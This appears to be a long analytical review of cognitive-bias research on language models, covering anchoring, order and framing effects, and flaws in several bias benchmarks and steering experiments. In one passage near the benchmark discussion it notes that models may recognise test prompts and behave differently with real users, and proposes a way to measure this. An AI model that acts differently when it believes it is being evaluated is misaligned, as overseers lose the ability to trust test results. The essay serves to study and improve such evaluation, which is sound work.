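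If models anchored because they stopped thinking too soon, longer reasoning should help. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 30 workplace decisions covering six alleged biases. Only anchoring went in the same direction as in people, and the effect was large. More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. But GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning whatever limit Kraishan set, so for that model the study compared only a little reasoning with none. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five questions that tested it, though with so few questions this could be chance (p = 0.057).

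These results give little support to a resource-rational defence of models, because they suggest that models don't always work out whether a number is relevant, even when they have time to.

Sometimes a model should ignore even an informative number. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores influence models that grade other models' work. An earlier score is evidence of quality, but a second grader is usually there to give an independent opinion. If two graders are each typically off by 10 points and their errors are independent, the average of their scores is typically off by about 7, but if the second grader copies the first, the average is still off by 10. Hiding the first score from the second grader is simpler than training the grader to ignore it.

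A number in the prompt can also change what a model claims to have found. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested models on passages with three to seven mistakes. Stating an error count in the prompt changed how many mistakes the models reported, which distorted scores based on that number. If a teacher says that an essay has six mistakes, the teacher is probably right, so a model that has found four has good reason to keep looking, but it should still report four if it can't find any more.

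To train this kind of judgment, developers could use pairs of prompts that give the same number but attribute it to different sources. Jhang built a test this way. One version of each question attributes the number to a random generator, and the other to a reliable reference. A good reasoner's anchoring index should be zero in the first version but can be higher in the second, unless the reasoner already knows the answer. Rewarding a model for ignoring the number in both versions would lower its anchoring index but teach it to disregard evidence.

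### Are order effects unavoidable?

Training would have limited value if anchoring were built into the way language models work. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) claim to prove in *Bias by Necessity* that it is. Most language models read from left to right, so their attention mechanism lets each word draw information only from itself and earlier words. Wu and colleagues argue that early words therefore have an advantage, that anchors must influence answers, and that removing order effects exactly would take an impractical amount of computation.

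Their first theorem is that, for any such model, reordering some inputs changes the answer. But they already assume that the output depends on position. The conclusion is also too weak to show a bias, since a model that understands English should respond differently to "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". For a bias, order would have to matter where it is irrelevant, and they don't prove that it must. A left-to-right model could, for example, average the information from all the items in a list with equal weight, so that their order made no difference.

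The theorem also relies on a claim that earlier words always receive more attention in total, which is false under the stated assumptions. In a three-word text, for example, the first and second words could attend only to themselves and the third only to the second. The second word would then receive twice as much attention as the first. The proof does not cover such cases because it treats later words as if they attended equally to everything before them.

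The second theorem concludes that an anchor must affect a model's answer because the model attends to it, but later steps in the model can discard what it attended to. Wu and colleagues estimate that, for typical models, the answer must carry at least 3.2 nats of information about the anchor (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A yes-or-no answer can carry at most 0.69 nats, so the estimate can't be true in general. The index of 0 for gpt-oss-120B on familiar facts also shows that an anchor can leave a model's typical answer unchanged.

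Wu and colleagues' third theorem gives the number of runs required by one remedy, which is to average the model's results over every possible order of the items. Ten items would take 3,628,800 runs. A program could instead sort the items alphabetically before they reach the model, so that the model receives the same text whatever the original order and one run is enough. Sorting doesn't stop the model from favouring whichever item comes first in the alphabet, but averaging over 100 random orders would reduce that effect to about 5 percentage points at most, by their formula.

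Their experiments show that anchoring was common in models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, but not that it is inevitable. They also cite anchoring rates of 17% to 57% from earlier work. At least part of that range comes from *The Bias is in the Details*, but its figures of 17.8% to 57.3% are averages over eight different biases.

Wu and colleagues also used their theory to predict how much more people would anchor on a number given before the background information than on one given after it. They predicted an effect of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations and reported 0.52. But the averages and spreads they give for the two groups imply an effect of about 0.79, above the predicted range.

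Order effects are still a practical problem, and Wu and colleagues' advice to vary the order and combine the results is sensible. Training and prompting can help too. In *CogBias*, instructions designed to reduce bias made models' choices 40.5% more independent of the order of the options. When a model compares only two answers, a developer can remove the effect of order completely by running both orders and averaging the scores.

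## Framing effects: the same choice described as a gain or a loss

Framing effects, in which wording alone changes a choice, are harder to defend than reliance on a base rate or a nearby number. The base rate or number may be relevant, but the two wordings describe the same outcomes.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another group of 155 read about deaths.

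| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

The two sure options are the same programme, and so are the two gambles. All of them lead to 200 survivors on average. It can be reasonable to prefer the certain result or to gamble on saving everyone. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of these people would have changed their choice when the wording changed.

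Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, called prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. As a simple illustration, suppose the value of saving x lives is √x and the value of losing x lives is −√x. The sure option is then better when the question is about lives saved:

√200 = 14.1, against 1/3 × √600 = 8.2

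and the gamble is better when it is about deaths:

−√400 = −20, against 2/3 × −√600 = −16.3

Framing effects violate invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, consider invariance more basic than the other principles of rational choice. Several theorists have dropped some of those other principles in response to counterexamples, but all of them have kept invariance.

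Medical training doesn't seem to protect people from the effect. In a study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery killed 10 of 100 patients during or soon after the operation, but 34 were alive after five years, compared with 22 after radiation. When people read how many patients survived, 18% chose radiation. When they read how many died, 44% did. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

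### Do the two versions mean the same thing?

The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. Someone who reads it this way might expect the sure programme to save 250 people, while the gamble saves only 200 on average. If the same person takes "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, they might expect 450 deaths under the sure programme, compared with an average of 400 under the gamble. It would then be sensible to choose the sure programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

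In one of Mandel's experiments, 64% of participants said they understood the number in this way, and those who took it as exact showed no framing effect. In another, he added the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option when it was described in terms of lives saved and 26% when it was described in terms of deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap therefore fell from 32 points to 16, but that drop could easily have been chance. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated this experiment in *Exactly* (2013) with about two and a half times as many people and still found a strong framing effect.

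A speaker's choice of words can also carry information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the treatments they favour and for 40% of the others. A patient who hears a survival rate should then double their odds that the doctor favours the treatment. In the disease problem, someone who mentions the sure programme's 200 survivors but not its 400 deaths may seem to be recommending it.

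Researchers can test both of these defences by stating the whole outcome. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, found that the framing effect could grow, disappear or reverse depending on which half of the outcome each option mentioned. This supports the view that people draw conclusions from what the question leaves out. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 people in a larger experiment, of whom 477 read full descriptions of both options. For example, one version gave the numbers saved and not saved, and the other gave the numbers who would die and not die. A framing effect remained, although most earlier studies had found that full descriptions eliminated it. Missing information explains part of the effect but probably not all of it.

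The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects even when people know that the descriptions are equivalent. His example is Agamemnon, who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis. He can see the killing as obeying Artemis or as murdering his child, and each description brings out a real reason. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, doubts that this argument extends to pairs such as a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure. Kühberger still rejects the charge of irrationality and thinks framing effects show how well human judgment adapts to its circumstances. But even if the survivors and the deaths in the disease problem give us different reasons, both reasons are present in both versions. Someone who knows this should weigh both, whichever one the question mentions.

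Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. They asked 150 people to make two decisions about money together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. Only 3% chose them. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined results, all of them chose the better pair. People are very surprised when they learn what they have done, so they seem to regard it as a mistake.

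### Early tests on language models

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave the disease problem to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023, then retested both and added GPT-4 that August. In its first test, each model chose the sure programme when the question was about lives saved and the gamble when it was about deaths. In August, Bard chose the sure programme for both wordings.

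GPT-4 calculated that both programmes would save 200 people on average, and chose the sure one because it avoided the risk of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as deaths, it calculated that both would lead to 400 deaths on average, and chose the gamble because it offered a chance that nobody would die. Both calculations treated the numbers as exact, so the "at least" defence doesn't apply.

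Thorstad accepts these framing effects as real and undesirable, but the evidence was thin. Talboy and Fuller report only one answer to each version of the choice per test, so a model choosing at random would show the human pattern a quarter of the time. They also told the models to imagine being human, so a model that copied a common human mistake may have been following instructions.

### Preferences and beliefs in twelve models

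In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study without that instruction. They tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, choosing a large advanced model, a smaller one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked each model 16 questions from psychology, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten were about beliefs, including the Linda problem, the card task and the gambler's fallacy.

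An answer counted as rational if it followed Bayes' rule and expected utility theory. Under that theory, the value of each final outcome is multiplied by its probability, and the best option is the one with the highest total. An answer counted as human-like if it departed from this standard in the way people usually do. All other answers went into a third group.

The models saw one question with two parts in the same prompt. In the first part, they had received $1,000 and chose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the second, they had received $2,000 and chose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Including the starting money, both parts offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the sure gain in the first part and the gamble in the second all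 100 times. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both parts every time.

The table counts the questions on which each large model gave mostly one kind of answer.

| Model | Preferences: mostly rational | Preferences: mostly human-like | Beliefs: mostly rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
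| Llama 3 70B | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

The large advanced models were 27 percentage points more likely than older models from the same company to give a human-like answer about preferences, and 41 points more likely to give a rational answer about beliefs. Larger models also gave fewer rational answers than smaller ones about preferences, but more about beliefs.

The models answered some questions about beliefs poorly. In a separate test, they saw a chart of a random series and had to forecast how it would continue. When forecasting one step ahead, the smaller models expected high or low values to last too long, while the large models' forecasts were close to the best possible. The large models made the same mistake as the smaller ones when forecasting five steps ahead.

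When Bini and colleagues told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, the share of rational answers rose by only about 4 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3 on questions about beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not improve the answers further on the three questions where they tried it. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and a warning to avoid those mistakes lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points compared with the short instruction alone.

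### Why the two kinds of question diverge

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computation help models answer probability questions correctly. They tested neither idea. Both fit the fact that a developer can check an answer about probability but usually can't check a preference. Inconsistent preferences are also easy to miss. Taking a sure $500 looks sensible, and so does gambling to avoid a loss, so someone who rated these answers separately might approve of both.

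The scoring may account for part of the difference. In the two-part question, a model that gambled both times did not count as rational, although liking risk is consistent with expected utility theory. Another question offered bets on two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with an unknown mix. All four large models always preferred the known mix, as most people do. This pattern violates expected utility theory, but it is one of the counterexamples that led some theorists to give up part of the theory, so it is a weaker case of bias than a choice that changes with the wording.

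### When a human preference is not an error

Bini and colleagues also asked the models whether they would accept an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. They counted accepting as rational, since the bet gains $5 on average. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always accepted, while Claude 3 Opus refused 66% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 88%. Refusing is the usual sign of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

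The right answer depends on whose money it is. Economists often assume that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm. Someone with wealth W should then accept only if

(W + 110) × (W − 100) > W²

which is true only when W is above $1,100. A poorer person should refuse, even by the standard of expected utility, and the question gave no information about wealth.

A richer client may simply hate losing money. If a loss matters twice as much to her as an equal gain, the bet is worth

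0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −45

to her. An adviser can point out that refusing many such bets will probably cost her money, but if she still prefers to refuse, a model that acts for her should respect that. Training it to accept every favourable bet would replace her attitude to risk with the developer's.

This doesn't excuse a recommendation that changes with the wording. Whether an outcome is a loss for the client should depend on her circumstances, such as what she owns now or needs for the rent, and not on whether a salesman compares it with $1,000 or $2,000.

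### How to steer an adviser with words

Suppose a client holds an investment that will pay $1,500 for certain. Her adviser is a model that values gains and losses by the square-root rule above and takes its reference point from the question. A salesman offers to swap the investment for an even chance of $2,000 or $1,000. He charges a $50 fee, so she would end up with $1,950 or $950.

The salesman describes everything as a loss from $2,000. Keeping the investment means a sure loss of $500, with a value of −√500 = −22.4. The exchange means an even chance of losing $50 or $1,050, with a value of

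0.5 × −√50 + 0.5 × −√1050 = −19.7

so the adviser recommends the exchange.

The salesman then offers to swap the gamble for a certain $1,400, which is $50 less than the gamble's average value. This time he describes everything as a gain over $950. The certain payment is a gain of $450, with a value of √450 = 21.2. The gamble is an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing, with a value of 0.5 × √1000 = 15.8. The adviser recommends the swap, and the client ends up with a certain payment $100 smaller than the one she started with.

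A salesman has to guess which wording will work on a person, but if many clients use the same model, he can first test hundreds of wordings on his own copy.

### Training for consistency

Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding a model for making the same recommendation across equivalent descriptions of a choice. But an adviser that always chose the sure option, as Bard did in August 2023, would pass this test and still be wrong for clients who want to take risks. The training examples should describe clients with different needs and attitudes, and reward recommendations that suit them. They should also include pairs that look equivalent but aren't, such as "200 will be saved" and "at least 200 will be saved", so that the model doesn't learn to ignore differences that matter.

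Tversky and Kahneman point out that people would satisfy invariance if they put every choice into one standard form before judging it. For the disease problem, that form could state both the survivors and the deaths for each outcome. The four-step procedure in Bini and colleagues' study began similarly, with an instruction to the models to list every possible level of final wealth, but the procedure didn't help. A developer could instead have a separate program rewrite the question, so that the adviser never receives the salesman's wording.

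## Benchmarks that score language models for cognitive bias

Developers want to know before releasing a model whether a salesman's wording can change its advice. Several research groups have built benchmarks that test many models for many alleged biases at once. Developers have since replaced the models tested in the three large studies described here, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the designs still matter because researchers reuse them.

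### How the tests work

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, chosen from a list of 188 mainly by how often publications on management mention them. For each bias they wrote a control template and a treatment template, which contains whatever is supposed to cause the bias. GPT-4o then filled the gaps in the templates to suit 200 management decisions, which produced 30,000 tests. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager chooses a budget level for promoting a new service. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

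The model answers the two versions separately, on a seven-point scale or by choosing a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In many of the tests, an unbiased model is one that gives the same answer twice. The usual score is

± (control answer − treatment answer) / larger of the two answers

with the sign chosen so that a positive score means a bias in the human direction. The division makes the same shift count for more at the bottom of the scale. Moving from 1 to 2 scores 0.5, while moving from 6 to 7 scores 0.14.

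All 20 models were biased on at least some tests. The highest average score was 0.54, for information bias, the habit of seeking information that can't affect a decision. Framing and survivorship bias averaged 0.41 and anchoring 0.39. On two tests the models showed the opposite of the usual human preference. They preferred change to the status quo, and they preferred to sell investments that had lost value rather than ones that had gained. More capable models were not clearly less biased.

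*The Bias is in the Details* uses 220 scenarios that the researchers wrote with psychologists. A program filled in each scenario 25 times with different phrases and numbers, and the researchers prepared every result at five levels of detail, making 27,500 prompts. The 45 models gave over 2.8 million responses in their own words. Another program worked out which option each response favoured, by searching for the option's text and checking whether the words around it were positive or negative. The resistance score is

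1 − biased answers / all answers

so an answer that has nothing to do with the question counts as resistance. Average scores ran from 0.427 for a very small Qwen model to 0.822 for OpenAI's o4-mini. More detailed prompts raised resistance to availability bias from 0.72 to 0.87. But they lowered resistance to overattribution, the habit of explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances, from 0.67 to as little as 0.52.

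*CogBias* combines four existing datasets, one for each family of biases: judgment (using Malberg and colleagues' tests), information processing, social stereotypes and response habits. It tests GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024, and scores each family separately. On the judgment tests, a model counts as biased if its answers shift by more than 10 percentage points between versions of a test. On opinion questions with shuffled options, the models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% by chance.

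The measure of position independence for these opinion questions is flawed because it gives a perfect score to a model that picks the first option half the time. A model that ignored position would pick it 36.8% of the time and score only 0.74 out of 1.

### Checking the answer keys

One test in *CogBias* gives a model an instruction, a reference answer and responses from two AI assistants, and has it choose the better response. The model then sees the same two responses in the opposite order. The answer key is sound because the order is no further evidence of quality once the model has read both responses. If one response is better, a model that picks whichever comes first both times must be wrong once.

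The models' choices depended on order for 30% to 66% of the pairs. But a model that chose at random would pick the first-listed response both times for a quarter of the pairs, so GPT-4o-mini's 30% could be mostly noise.

A test of availability bias in Malberg and colleagues' dataset has a worse answer key. The model plays a marketing manager at CleanWave and estimates how likely another company's new line of eco-friendly cleaning products is to succeed. The treatment version adds that GreenLife Products recently launched a similar line and increased its market share by 25%. A model that raises its estimate is scored as biased.

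But GreenLife's success is evidence that customers want such products. An observer who starts out thinking that every success rate for these launches is equally likely should put the probability of success at 1/2 before the news and 2/3 after it. This follows from Laplace's rule of succession, (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of successes in n launches. The nearest available answers are 50% and 70%, and this 20-point shift counts as biased in *CogBias* and scores 0.29 on Malberg and colleagues' measure. Someone who knows more about product launches should move less, and someone who thinks GreenLife has already won the customers might even lower the estimate. The answer key is right only for someone who has reason to treat the news as irrelevant.

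*The Bias is in the Details* includes a test about which of two men is more likely to be a photographer. Benjamin has tattoos and a baggy designer shirt, and James is formally dressed. Gemma 2 9B chose Benjamin, noting that clothing doesn't settle the matter but that his style is more common in creative fields. The researchers marked this as biased, because the unbiased answer was "It could be either".

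Suppose that 3% of men who dress like Benjamin are photographers and 1% of men who dress like James are. Neither man is likely to be one, but Benjamin is three times as likely as James. The mistake about Steve was to ignore that farmers outnumber librarians. This question involves only one occupation, so the model has no such difference to ignore. The answer "It could be either" is true but leaves out who is more likely. A company may still not want a model to guess people's jobs from their tattoos, but that would be a rule about treating people fairly, and the test should present it as one.

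A small change in the question can make such an answer key correct. *CogBias* includes a story about two presenters at an AIDS awareness event, a gay man and a lesbian, and asks the model who is HIV positive. The right answer is that this can't be determined, even if infection rates differ between the two groups, because the story doesn't include that information.

### Problems in the highest-scoring tests

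Some of the largest biases that Malberg and colleagues report come from tests on which a careful reasoner would also score well above zero. In their test of survivorship bias, the model is told that, say, 93% of the good items in a group share a characteristic, and rates how useful that characteristic is for telling good items from bad. In the control version, it is also told that about the same share of the bad items have the characteristic, which makes it almost useless. The treatment version omits the information about bad items. A careful reasoner might choose 1 out of 7 in the control version and the midpoint, 4, in the treatment version, for lack of information. Under the usual formula, those answers give a bias score of 0.75, and GPT-4o scored 0.79.

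The test of information bias simplifies a 1988 experiment in which people ordered medical tests that could not change the treatment. Malberg and colleagues describe a plan to the model. In one version they ask how confident it is in going ahead, and in the other they ask whether more information is needed. High answers to both count as bias. Information bias had the highest average score in the study, but this is weak evidence of error. More information could change most business plans, so a manager who is confident in a plan may still sensibly want it.

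In the test of the illusion of control, the model is told that an activity usually succeeds half the time. Some versions add that the model is highly familiar with the activity. The test counts any estimate above 50% as an illusion, although familiarity is a good reason to expect better results than usual.

The loss aversion test offers a certain gain of a, or an even chance of gaining λa or losing a, with λ above 2. Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as more profitable on average, but its average value is

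(λ − 1)/2 × a

which is greater than a only when λ is above 3. At λ = 2.5, the gamble is worth 0.75a, and a model that takes the better option counts as loss averse. Even with a higher λ, a cautious client could reasonably refuse, as with the favourable bet in Bini and colleagues' study.

Malberg and colleagues read 300 of the tests to check whether GPT-4o had filled the gaps as instructed, and found three with flaws that could affect the logic. But the problem with the GreenLife test is in the template, so GPT-4o can follow the instructions perfectly and still produce a test like it.

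### What a single score hides

A model can become more consistent and less accurate at the same time. Suppose that product launches succeed 50% of the time in general, and 60% of the time when a similar product has just done well. Three models start with an estimate of 50%. The table shows their answers after the news about GreenLife, with the average Brier penalty for each answer.

| Model | Answer after the news | Bias score | Brier penalty |
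|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the news | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Responds correctly | 60% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Over-reacts | 90% | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The bias score correctly identifies the third model as the worst, but it ranks the first above the second. Training for a score of zero would teach the second model to ignore useful evidence.

A low average score can also come from noise. In a test by Malberg and colleagues, a baseline that answered at random had an average bias of about 0. They present this as a strength of the measure, but it also means random answers get a nearly perfect average. Suppose the right answer is 40% in both versions of a test. One model outputs 40% in the control version and 50% in the treatment version. Another outputs 10% or 70% at random each time. The second model has no bias on average but is always 30 points off, while the first is never off by more than 10.

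The problem is easier to see when the absolute values of the scores are averaged. The random baseline scores 0.54, and the real models score between 0.32 and 0.41. The smallest Llama model had a surprisingly low average bias, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests.

Bias scores also leave out the cost of producing an answer. In *The Bias is in the Details*, QwQ-32B, which is trained to reason at length before answering, had an average resistance to bias of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without that training. If each biased answer costs a user 10 cents, QwQ-32B saves about 1 cent per answer, so it is worth using only if the extra reasoning costs less than that. The extra reasoning would almost certainly be worth paying for in a medical decision, but it might not be for sorting millions of emails.

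### Steering models away from bias

*CogBias* also tested whether instructions could reduce the biases. They worked well against a preference for the first option but made the judgment scores slightly worse. On choices between earlier and later rewards, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 21.8%. The paper suggests that the instructions may have interfered with valid heuristics.

The difference between families may have other causes. Telling a model that the options are in random order identifies exactly what it should ignore, whereas telling it to think carefully and stick to objective facts doesn't settle whether a smaller reward now is better than a larger one later. "Accuracy" on the judgment tests also means giving the same answer as in the control version, so a model that changes its answer for a good reason loses marks.

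The researchers then tried steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. At each layer of the model, this activity is a long list of numbers. They recorded it for pairs of prompts, one encouraging an alleged bias and one discouraging it, and took the average difference, v. They then replaced the activity h with

h − α × v

where α is the strength of the steering. In the judgment pairs, one prompt stated that similar past cases are often a reliable guide to the future, and the other stated that they are not. If the steering worked as intended, it would make a model disregard evidence such as GreenLife's success.

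Steering reduced the bias scores by 26% to 32%. The paper's summary reports this alongside a negligible loss of ability for Llama on 25 other benchmarks, but the two results mostly come from different steering strengths.

| Model and family | Strength for the main bias result | Strength for the ability tests | Average change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgment | 2.6 | 0.1 | +0.1 points |
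| Llama, information processing | 3.0 | 0.1 | +0.3 points |
| Llama, social | 1.7 | 0.1 | −0.9 points |
| Llama, response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 points |
| Qwen, judgment | 3.0 | 2.2 | −19.0 points |
| Qwen, information processing | 3.0 | 1.8 | −10.8 points |
| Qwen, social | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 points |
| Qwen, response | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.1 points |

At a strength of 0.1, Llama's bias scores fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. In a preliminary trial with very easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above. The main results for Llama used strengths of 1.6 to 3.0, so its bias scores may have fallen partly because it had stopped giving sensible answers.

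Qwen's accuracy fell sharply on some benchmarks, including by 50.5 points on medical exam questions when the researchers steered it against judgment biases. They think judgment and information-processing biases are deeply rooted heuristics, while social and response biases are shallower habits that come from later training. The table suggests a simpler explanation for the lost ability. Qwen may have lost more because they steered it about twenty times as strongly against the first two families as against the other two.

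A comparison with random directions also counts against the idea that the researchers had located the biases. Subtracting the learned direction lowered the bias scores by 0.120 on average, and subtracting a random direction at the same strength lowered them by 0.113. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the eight comparisons, and the random directions did better in three. Directions learned from one family also worked about as well on the others. Almost any disturbance to a model seems to lower its score on these tests.

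### Familiar questions and recognisable tests

A model can also get a good score because it has seen the questions before. Malberg and colleagues published their tests and asked people not to train models on them, but the tests can still end up in text collected from the web. *CogBias* takes its stereotype questions from a dataset published in 2022, two years before the models it tested were released. A model that has learned the expected answers may reason no better on other questions, and it will also have learned any mistakes in the answer key.

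Filling old templates with new names and numbers is only a partial remedy because a model can learn to recognise the template. A better check is to write new questions that look like the old ones but have different correct answers. Jhang's anchoring questions, which use both random and reliable sources, are one example.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, since few real requests begin with "Suppose you are a marketing manager" and end with eleven numbered percentages. A model could ignore the 87% in such a test and still be influenced by a number in a client's email. *The Bias is in the Details* uses prompts closer to ordinary requests, in which users describe themselves and ask for help. In one, a craftsman asks what a tool usually weighs.

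Malberg and colleagues' test of social desirability bias suggests a way to measure this problem. They ask a model whether a statement is true of it, saying in one version that the answer will stay confidential and in the other that it will be public. Testers could adapt this method to any bias by presenting the same choice once as a test and once as part of ordinary work. If the answers differ, the benchmark score is a poor guide to how the model behaves with users.

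### The case for testing consistency

Benchmark developers can reply that an inconsistent model is a practical problem whatever philosophers decide about rationality. If a city uses a model to compare bids for a contract, and the winner depends on which bid the model reads first, the losing company has a fair complaint even if the model's habit can be defended. The same applies when a model rates a manager's performance higher if it is described as a 90% success rate rather than a 10% failure rate.

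Like the Martingale Score, consistency tests work even when nobody knows the right answer, as with a ten-year forecast. Using many tests also helps, because a quirk of one prompt matters much less across 200 different scenarios than it did in Talboy and Fuller's small study.

This is a strong case for tests like the one that swaps two responses, but it doesn't extend to the GreenLife test, because the added sentence gives the model a reason to change its answer.

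### What a better test would report

Benchmarks would be better if researchers stated in advance how a rational reasoner with the same information would respond. Dorst did this for his city quiz by simulating a perfect test-taker. For the GreenLife test, researchers could simulate reasoners with a range of plausible beliefs about product launches. If the simulated reasoners' estimates after the news ran from 45% to 67%, a model that answered 60% would pass and one that answered 90% would fail. If the range were wide, researchers would know that the test can detect only large errors.

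The benchmark should also report how accurate the model is on questions with known outcomes, how much its answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, and how much computation they take.

Finally, testers should include changes that ought to affect a model's answer as well as changes that ought not to. Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail and 100 that differ in a relevant one. A model that ignores every detail gets only the first 100 right, and a model that reacts to every detail gets only the second 100 right. Without the second 100, the model that ignores every detail would get a perfect score.

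## Models that imitate people or learn from their judgments

A benchmark score can show that a model shares a pattern with people, but not where the pattern came from. The model may have copied it from human text, acquired it in later training, or developed it because it faced the same problem people do. If the model only copied the pattern, the resemblance is weak evidence about whether the pattern is rational.

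### Swapping the training data

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a chatbot on examples of instructions and good responses. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested which stage shapes a model's alleged biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own original set of instruction examples and, separately, on the other's. They ran each combination three times with different random settings and scored the resulting models for 32 alleged biases. Thirty of the tests came from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark.

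If the instruction examples create the patterns, models fine-tuned on the same examples should have similar scores. If pretraining creates them, models built from the same pretrained model should have similar scores whatever examples they were fine-tuned on. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between the points.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
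|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction examples | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Pretraining mattered more, and this also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. But models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer to each other than to other models, so a lot of the variation has other causes.

Fine-tuning also brought out patterns that were barely visible before. One test measured whether a believable conclusion affects how a model judges an argument. Both pretrained models scored close to zero, but after their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues think pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning makes visible. Alternatively, the pretrained models may have answered almost at random because they hadn't yet learned to answer questions, and random answers average about zero.

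The experiment doesn't show that human text is the source. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as training text, and any of these could explain their different results. A survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, attributes bias to pretraining text, model design and biased human raters.

### Copying behaviour described in a prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested copying more directly by telling models how people behave and then asking the models to choose. They ran hundreds of separate sessions with two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. In one experiment, they told the models that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had the same value but that people preferred one, for example choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure payment and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits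 or 10 Tanas with equal chances.

The models followed the human preference in 37.5% of sessions when the sure payment was also 10, and in 17.0% when it was only 5, so that taking it halved the average payoff. Following the majority is reasonable when it costs nothing, since shops might accept the popular currency more readily, but giving up half the money for this is harder to defend.

In another experiment, on loss aversion, the models read about people who had accepted or refused coin tosses that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. In some sessions these people were loss averse, and in others they were keen to gamble. The models then considered the same bets, and the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to a loss compared with an equal gain. Qwen's average weight was 1.74 after reading about loss-averse people and about 0.93 after reading about keen gamblers. GPT-4o's averages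 were about 1.24 and 1.07.

GPT-4o copied people more when the bet was to win $6 or lose $5 than when the two amounts were equal, even though refusing the first bet gives up 50 cents on average and refusing the second costs nothing. It also copied them about as much whether the experiment described to it had 43 participants or 10,583. The larger sample should have carried more weight, because a 60% majority among 43 people could easily be chance.

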